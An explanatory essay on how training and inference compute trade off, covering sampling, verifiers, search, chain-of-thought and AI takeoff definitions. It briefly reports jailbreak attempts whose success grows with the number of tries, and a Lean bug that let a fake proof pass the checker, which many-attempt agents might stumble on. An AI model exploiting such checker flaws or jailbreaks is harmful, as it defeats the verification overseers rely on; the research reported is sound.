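# Trading training compute for inference compute, and what it means for AI takeoff

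## Two ways to spend compute on an AI system

AI systems like today's chatbots and coding agents use compute when they are trained and again each time someone runs them. A developer who wants better results can use more compute at either stage, by training a larger model on more data, or by letting an existing model work longer on each question or make many attempts and keep the best. Within limits, compute at one stage can substitute for compute at the other, so a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more if it runs for much longer on each question. This tradeoff affects both the cost of AI and forecasts of its development. If a current model run with enough compute can match a better model that nobody has trained yet, some abilities will appear earlier than they would through training alone, though at a high price and for few users.

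Both kinds of compute are measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The amounts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the training program runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces the behavior that led to success. Training compute is the computation used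 across all these stages.

Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. The model produces one token, the computer appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to produce the next.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives two rules of thumb for the compute a language model needs. Running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training it takes about 6ND FLOP in total, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 2N comes from two operations per parameter: to process one token, the computer multiplies once by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Training needs this same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute because each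 multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to find the correction to the parameter and one to carry the error to the layer before. Together, the two passes take about 6N FLOP per token.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the 32-billion-parameter model, N is 32.2 billion (excluding the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back), and pre-training used 22 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × (3.22 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes 2 × (3.22 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

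Two corrections matter for current systems. The first is that many of them are "mixtures of experts", in which a small routing network sends each token through only a few of the model's many blocks. For these models, N in both rules is the number of parameters used for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. It needs as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model, although all 47 billion parameters have to be held in memory.

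The 2N rule also needs correcting for long texts, because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, and that computation grows with the length of the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives 2N as the limit for large models or short texts. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the missing term adds about 13% to the compute per token of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model on a text of 8,192 tokens, the length its developers used in pre-training. On a text of 100,000 tokens, the missing term is about 1.6 times as large as 2N itself. Designers are working to reduce this computation. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor when the text is a million tokens long.

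### One answer, all answers, and training

People arguing about whether inference takes a lot of compute often mix up three quantities. A 1,000-token answer from the K2 model takes about 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training the model took as much compute as 66 billion such answers, so by that comparison inference takes very little.

Over a model's life, the compute used for all its answers equals the compute used to train it when 2N times the number of tokens served reaches 6ND. N cancels, so this happens at 3D tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. For the K2 model that is 66 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, from early 2024, that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. One model serving that much traffic would pass 66 trillion in under two years. So a popular model can easily use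 more compute answering users than it used in training, although each answer takes a negligible fraction of either total.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, observed that for many language models, the number of FLOP used in a single inference (one pass through the model, which yields one token) is close to the square root of the number used in training. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and 3 × 10¹¹ to run once; the square root of the first number is about 5 × 10¹¹.

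The square-root rule follows from the other two if developers increase parameters and data in proportion, because training compute then grows as N² and inference compute as N. But developers have not kept to that proportion. Dividing the square root of 6ND by 2N gives √(1.5 × D/N), so the rule's error depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and the rule was accurate to within a factor of two. The K2 model had nearly 700, and the square root of its training compute is about 32 times the compute it uses per token. For the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4*, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, the factor is about 60. Developers now overtrain small models, giving them far more text than would minimise training compute, because the resulting models take less compute to run. The square-root rule has therefore become a poor guide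 to the compute needed for a single token.

The gap that the rule describes still exists and has, if anything, widened. Using a billion tokens of the K2 model on one problem would take only about 1/66,000 of the compute used to pre-train it. A user with a few valuable problems can therefore add a great deal of inference compute before it becomes large relative to training compute, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has very little room to do so.

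### The constant-performance curve

An AI system can be plotted as a point on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude. Like a contour line on a map, a constant-performance curve joins all the points with the same level of performance on a task, such as solving 60% of the problems in a programming contest. The curve slopes down to the right because a system with more training needs less inference to do equally well. Curves for higher performance lie further up and to the right.

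The slope of the curve is the exchange rate, or how many OOMs of one kind of compute replace one OOM of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson found that drawing more samples from AlphaCode, a program-writing system from 2022, could replace one OOM of training compute with about 1.5 OOMs of extra inference compute. At that rate, a system that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁴ per answer performs the same as one that took 10²⁴ to train and uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ per answer. In general, if β OOMs of training compute trade for α OOMs of inference compute, a system with training compute T and inference compute I performs the same as one with 10^(−βt) × T and 10^(αt) × I, for any moderate value of t. These systems lie along a straight line on the chart.

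"Moderate" is needed because real curves bend at the ends. A model with too little training may keep giving wrong answers however many attempts it gets. At the other end, a system cannot make fewer than one attempt, and past some point more training no longer lets a smaller model match a larger one. The span is the range over which one kind of compute can still be traded for the other. Where that range ends is partly a choice. Villalobos and Atkinson set the limit where saving one more OOM of either kind would take six OOMs of the other. Most single techniques in their study had spans of one or two OOMs.

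Different techniques move a system in different directions along its curve. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists overtraining and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as ways to use more compute in training and less in inference. Search, repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning do the reverse.

Each curve applies to one task, and two systems that are equal on one task may not be equal on another. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* are a current example. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model, Flash, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute of the larger, Pro. Flash reaches results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when it is given a larger budget of thinking tokens. It stays behind on tests of factual knowledge, as one would expect if a model cannot reason its way to a fact that never got into its parameters. It also trails on the hardest agent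 tasks, which require many actions with software tools. Even the reasoning result may not show extra inference compute making up for less training compute. Flash has 13 billion active parameters and Pro has 49 billion, so on short texts Flash can produce nearly four times as many tokens with the same number of operations. Its longer thinking uses more inference compute than Pro's only when it exceeds that ratio.

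Better methods move the whole curve, so training and inference compute can both fall instead of one being traded for the other. Another model in *K2-Horizon*, a mixture of experts with about 4.7 billion active parameters, comes within a few points of the 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark after training on the same data. It takes roughly a seventh as much compute to train and a seventh as much per token to run. The usual way to account for such gains is "effective compute", which multiplies compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

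### Parallel and sequential inference

Suppose a user has 100,000 tokens of the K2 model to spend on one problem. The user could run 100 separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each, or have the model write a single 100,000-token chain of reasoning. By the 2N rule, both use 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The separate attempts don't depend on one another, so with enough chips they can run in parallel and all finish in the time of one, which is ten seconds if a copy of the model produces 100 tokens a second. But the model can't use the mistakes in one attempt to improve another, and a verifier has to pick out the good answer at the end. The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring model or a person.

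The long chain is sequential, so each step can use the results of earlier steps, correct a mistake or abandon an approach that has failed. Each step must also wait for the one before it, and at 100 tokens a second the chain takes about 17 minutes. Extra chips do not shorten it the way they shorten a batch of attempts. Its duration depends on serial speed, the rate at which one copy gets through steps that must follow one another. The chain also uses about 2.6 times as much compute as the 2N rule estimates, because attention has to process an ever longer text.

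Systems often combine the two, for example by running several long chains at once and comparing their conclusions. The distinction still matters because the constant-performance curve shows only the number of operations. Two systems at the same point on the chart can differ a hundredfold in how long a user waits, and many independent guesses may solve a problem that one long chain can't, or the reverse.

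### What "takeoff" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large effects to surpassing humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects more than ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond all of humanity combined, calling minutes to days fast, months or years moderate, and decades or centuries slow. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. In an older debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric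 framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

These definitions involve three questions that people often conflate. When does a capability first exist in any system, at any price? How steeply does capability rise around that time? How widely can people use the capability? The answers can vary independently. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is built around the distinction between the first two. Advanced AI could come soon or late, and in either case capability could rise steeply or gradually.

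The more inference compute a task takes, the fewer times a developer can run it on the same chips. If a developer's chips can produce 100 billion tokens a day from a model, they can serve 100 million requests with 1,000-token answers, but only 10,000 difficult tasks that take 10 million tokens each. The model would be capable of the difficult tasks, but almost nobody could use it for them. Davidson makes a related distinction between a takeoff in capabilities and a takeoff in impact, which also depends on decisions about deployment and on bottlenecks outside AI.

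The phrase "slow takeoff" has caused much confusion. In Christiano's sense it means a smooth rise, which can begin sooner. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* overlays graphs of the two kinds of takeoff, and the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point. This assumes that both curves reach the top on the same date. If they only start together, the steeper one gets there first. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that the smooth version may well finish earlier too, because useful AI would speed up AI development throughout, not just at the end. Raemon worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would think they had more years to prepare.

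"Continuous" is not a safe replacement, because a continuous curve can still be nearly vertical. From here on, *gradual* and *sudden* describe how fast a rise happens, regardless of when it happens. A gradual rise is spread over enough time that people live and work with the intermediate stages. In a sudden rise, most of the increase comes in a short time compared with the earlier trend.

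## Many attempts and search: buying performance in parallel

The simplest way to use more inference compute on a problem is repeated sampling. The user gives the model the same problem k times and collects k answers. The answers differ because the software draws each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns, and a small early difference can lead to a different method later. A verifier then checks each answer or ranks them all, and the user keeps one.

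The gain depends on how often the model produces a correct answer and how well the verifier recognises it. The analysis is easiest if we first assume that the verifier never errs and account for its mistakes later.

### How success rises with the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem the model solves one time in a hundred, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. On average, the first success takes 1/p attempts. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one right answer among k attempts "coverage" or "pass@k".

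On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each extra attempt. Over a whole benchmark, coverage rises much more slowly, because p, the success rate per attempt, differs from problem to problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of hard school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solves them 27% of the time on average. If p were 27% for every problem, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and nearly all later attempts go into the hard ones. Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, another small model, had a correlation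 of 0.80 across problems.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out which mixtures of problems produce the slow curves. In their simplest case, p takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Half the problems remain unsolved after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99, so each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as many attempts. By contrast, ten attempts at a single problem with a p of 50% would cut the chance of failure to about one in a thousand.

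More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls as k^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and on attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. In both cases, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law. The exception was one Llama model that attackers could break on every request within their budget. It had no cluster of nearly impossible cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

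### Long tasks and checkable steps

Many tasks have a tiny p because they are long. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and needs about 194 full attempts on average. At 80% per step, the probability is 0.8^50, or about 0.0014%, and the average rises to about 70,000 attempts. Training that lifts the model from 80% to 90% therefore reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 360, or 2.6 OOMs. On a 100-step task, the reduction would be 5.1 OOMs. A developer can easily use far more compute on samples than the extra training would have required.

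If the verifier can check each step and the model can redo the ones that fail, a step with a 90% success rate takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the model runs about 56 steps in all. At 80%, it runs about 63. The table gives the average number of steps the model runs, assuming that a failed attempt always runs until the next check.

| When the verifier checks | 90% success per step | 80% success per step |
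|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 9,700 | 3.5 million |
| After every ten steps | 143 | 466 |
| After every step | 56 | 63 |

With a check after every step, the better model saves only 11% of the inference compute, whereas the same improvement in training was worth 360 times as many samples without those checks. The exchange rate therefore depends on how finely someone can check the work, as well as on the model and the task.

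Imperfect step checks still help. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct step and one in ten wrong steps. At 90% success per step, about 98.9% of accepted steps are correct, and a 50-step run has a 58% chance of containing no errors, up from 0.5% without checks. At 80% success per step, that chance is 29%.

The arithmetic holds only if the model can eventually get every step right. If p is zero for one step, retrying it is useless. The arithmetic also requires errors to be visible when they happen, but a bad early design decision in a program may cause no trouble until much later.

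### What many attempts achieved from 2021 to 2024

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier for a field that had none. They had people write 8,500 school-level mathematics problems and fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family to solve them. The fine-tuned model then produced 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

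With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion that answered once, a gain equivalent to a 30-fold increase in size. Having the smaller model write 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size score them takes about seven times as much inference compute as one solution from the larger model. If both models were pre-trained on the same amount of text, about 0.8 OOMs of extra inference compute replaced 1.5 OOMs of training compute, which is an unusually good rate. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger batches contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

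AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests, used far more samples. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs per problem but submitted at most ten, so most of the method was about choosing which ones to submit. The system first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs all give the same outputs, while incorrect ones tend to fail in different ways.

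The best version of AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples each, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. A thousandfold increase in samples thus added 13 percentage points. Without the grouping step, the same 41-billion-parameter model needed a million samples to reach 31.8%, so choosing better among samples cut the number needed to reach that score by a factor of ten. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3% of participants.

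The ten-submission limit also affects the exchange rate. Under that limit, AlphaCode's rate is about 1.5 OOMs of inference for one OOM of training. In their study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson also fitted curves for a system that may submit every sample. At low accuracy, up to two OOMs of training compute then traded for three to four of inference, and near perfect accuracy four OOMs traded for six. They had little confidence in the larger figure, which extrapolates over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the returns to more samples did run out.

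*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics problems, formal proofs and programming contests, and with up to 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests in software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system of the time resolved 43% in a single attempt. The benchmark's own grading tests identified the successful attempts. A programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests, so 56% is an upper limit on what a user could have obtained.

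Several cheap attempts could also cost less than a single expensive one. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39. With equal inference compute, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three of the benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better on contest programming. Going from one attempt to 10,000 raised the share of contest problems Gemma-2B solved from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the models in the older Pythia family were too weak to benefit and still solved none.

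The verifier made the largest difference. Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold increase in inference compute. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the answer had to be picked by majority vote or a trained scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't find a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the scoring model couldn't either. Automatic tests were also unreliable in some cases. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had test suites that could give different results for the same program, and the tests for 35 of 122 programming contest problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

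### Search in the board game Hex

Unlike repeated sampling, where every attempt starts from scratch, tree search uses earlier results to decide where to look next. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, uses a neural network to estimate which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It evaluates each new position with the network and updates its estimates for the moves that led there, so later additions concentrate on the better lines of play. Inference compute is roughly proportional to the number of positions, or nodes, in the tree. The network's own evaluations serve as the verifier, and the search is partly sequential because each addition depends on earlier ones.

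*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used this method to measure the exchange directly. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies during training, and played them against one another and against a program that plays perfectly on these boards. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times (1.2 OOMs) less search to stay equally strong, down to the minimum of one node.

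Jones had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than computation in training, and was surprised that one could be traded for the other so simply. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network for every position that may come up. Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. The same odds arise if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. The player with twice the compute draws two-thirds of the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Jones left open whether the match is a coincidence. If it isn't, training works a little like repeated sampling, where more compute gives more chances to find a good strategy.

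Epoch AI repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the rate at which search replaces training changes with skill. Among weak players, it took slightly more than 1.6 OOMs of search to replace one OOM of training. Among strong players, 1.1 OOMs of search replaced 1.6 OOMs of training. Larger networks alone did not reach perfect play, so beyond a certain strength more search became necessary. At perfect play there was no tradeoff, because one combination needed the least of both kinds of compute.

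A single rate like Jones's is therefore an average of a slope that varies along the curve. Performance in Hex also has a maximum, which many real tasks lack. Epoch AI expects the span to shrink where systems approach perfect performance and to stay roughly constant where they are far from it.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Work from 2025 and 2026 explains why sampling so often levels off, and why it sometimes makes results worse. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. Let τ be the probability that it accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the user submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of success after k attempts is

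(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, so success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose that the verifier accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The ceiling is then 92% for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, 50% for one it solves 1% of the time, and 9% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. To get the same benefit from a model that is ten times less likely to be right, the verifier must be about ten times less likely to accept a wrong answer. This limits the span regardless of the price of compute. Once p falls below f, further attempts produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts than right ones.

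*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematics answers that human experts re-graded. The more attempts it took before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

Asking several judges may not solve this, because they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on a 500-problem version of MATH were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

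A verifier that ranks answers by score can do worse than level off. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With a few samples, right answers win if their average score is higher. With many, the extremes matter, and the group whose scores vary more produces the highest score. If scores follow bell curves with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the wrong answers catch up at about

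n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

provided that the right answers have the higher mean and the wrong ones the wider spread. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. Increase the second difference to 0.5 and it drops to seven. Contests of this kind would explain the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions. Even when right answers win in the long run, the chance of error in this model usually shrinks as a power of the number of samples, more slowly than the exponential fall that a perfect verifier gives.

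*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The system tries to predict a number by drawing k guesses from a bell curve, and a judge prefers guesses close to its own estimate of the right value. If the judge's estimate is close to the truth, error keeps falling as k grows. If it is far off, error rises once k passes a best value. With a perfect judge who always picks the best guess, error falls as 1/k², because the closest guess is typically at a distance proportional to 1/k from the target and the model measures error as distance squared. The advantage of drawing more guesses over collecting more training data shrinks as the task gets harder. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number of samples in tests on the school-level mathematics problems, with small language models as solvers and judges.

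These results make it hard to state an exchange rate for sampling without specifying the verifier. Iyengar proposes measuring the verifier's error rates on a small set of problems with known answers, then using them to calculate how to divide the budget among attempts, models and checks. On seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points on at least one of them.

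### Proof checkers and the large proofs of 2026

Formal mathematics has the verifier closest to the ideal. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a program, and the computer accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from statements already proved. This makes f nearly zero. A large proof can also be divided into smaller statements that Lean checks one by one. Both conditions make inference compute more useful, and AI developers used a great deal of it in 2026.

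In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Dozens of copies of Claude finished it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, so the project took roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem. Six billion tokens is a lot for one problem, but generating them takes very little compute compared with training.

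The agents needed a way to coordinate as well as a good checker and plenty of compute. In Anthropic's initial attempts, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform built by a group that included researchers from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, which lets people and agents work on different parts in parallel. An agent could pick an unproved statement, try until Lean accepted a proof, and leave the result for others to use. A failed try wasted only the work on that statement, as in the 50-step task with a check after every step.

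Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is sensible to attempt. If an agent posts a false lemma, no number of attempts will prove it. So the agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false ones early. The agents also had a published human proof to follow, so the main steps were known to be true and to lead to the goal. A team working on an open problem has to find those steps as well as prove them.

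The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, is an even clearer case of length as the main obstacle. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* puts the human proof at 15,000 pages. In a thread in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2024), one contributor thought the proof's length made it hopeless for people to formalize in Lean but a fitting challenge for AI, because its arguments need less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

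Large teams of agents have also found new results. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, a case in which these equations for fluid flow break down. The result settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Lean checked it. Both this result and the Fermat proof show that developers can put billions of tokens into one problem and get a usable result when checking is reliable and takes little compute. Neither gives an exchange rate between training and inference compute, which would require running weaker and stronger models on the same theorem.

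Even a proof checker has some rate of false acceptance. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) used a bug in Lean to make a tiny "proof" of the theorem show up as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a flaw matters more as the number of attempts grows, because an agent making millions of them may find it by accident. Anthropic also ran its proof through two independent external checkers, so an invalid proof would have had to get past those as well.

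## Longer thinking: buying performance in sequence

A language model can often solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong if it writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Like repeated sampling, this uses extra inference compute, but each step can build on the steps before it.

### How written steps extend a calculation

To produce a token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, often between 30 and 100. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token, no matter how hard the question is.

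A model can get around the fixed number of layers in each pass by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass starts again from the first layer with that result available. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can go through up to 60,000 layers in sequence, compared with 60 for a one-token answer. To add 1, 21, 40 and 12, the model can write 22, then 62, then 74, so no pass has to add more than two numbers.

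Larger problems take more tokens to solve. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four kinds of problem to five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The problems included adding up to 500 numbers and checking whether a string of brackets closes properly. Among correct answers, the number of tokens grew as a power of the problem's size. The larger models could solve larger problems, but their correct answers were not systematically shorter. One explanation the researchers offer is that an algorithm needs a certain number of operations whichever model runs it. If so, larger models can't skip steps, and they use more compute on each one. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much compute as a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write an answer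 of the same length.

### How a model learns to use thousands of tokens

Longer thinking helps only if the model uses it well. Pre-training data contains few examples of such thinking for the model to imitate, because people usually publish a finished argument without the failed attempts and corrections that led to it.

Reinforcement learning supplies the missing practice. The training program picks a problem with a checkable answer, such as a competition question with a numerical solution or a programming task with tests, and the model writes several chains of thought for it. The program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to mark the individual steps. GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each chain's score with the average for that problem, then makes the tokens in the better chains more likely and those in the worse chains less likely. Habits such as checking a result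 or starting again become more frequent if they tend to lead to right answers. If every chain fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing, so the current model has to be able to solve the problems at least some of the time.

This kind of training is itself partly inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute for such training into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. In the best runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, updates took about 72% of the compute when simple rules scored the answers, but only about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning. These were small experiments with chains of at most 2,048 tokens. Longer chains take more compute to generate and to learn from, so long thinking requires more compute during training as well as afterwards.

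### The o1 charts and the cost of logarithmic returns

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. On AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school math students, o1 answered 74% of questions correctly with one attempt each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9%, and taking a majority vote among 64 answers per question raised that only to 13%.

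The announcement also charted o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning and, separately, against inference compute. Both compute axes were logarithmic, and the points on each chart lay close to a rising straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but each seems to span about two OOMs. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

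A straight line on such a chart means that equal gains in accuracy require equal multiples of compute. On the inference chart, each gain of ten percentage points multiplies the compute by about 2.2. If an answer costs $1 at 20% accuracy, it costs about $2.15 at 30%, $46 at 70% and $100 at 80%, so the first ten points add $1.15 to the cost of each answer and the last ten add $54. On the reinforcement learning chart, each ten-point gain multiplies the compute by about four.

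Whether this is a bad bargain depends on the task. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that logarithmic returns may hold back everyday use of AI, but suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The average cost of a percentage point doesn't matter to a buyer who needs one such result.

The straight lines are also weak evidence of how well o1 thinks. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that repeated sampling produces similar lines through the middle of its range, though the curve bends at either end. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but he couldn't tell from the charts by how much. The majority votes are somewhat better evidence, since a vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o scored far below a single answer from o1, but they aren't conclusive, because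 a vote discards right answers that are rare.

### Separating better thinking from longer thinking

A reasoning model writes much more than the model it was trained from, and it may also reason better at any given length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure these two effects separately. Ord took Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model, assumed its base was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, and used Epoch AI's data on their scores and output lengths.

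The reasoning model's score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of answer length. Ord used this trend to estimate the score the reasoning model would get if its answers were as short as the base model's. The difference between this estimate and the base model's score is the gain from better reasoning, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer chains of thought.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
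|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

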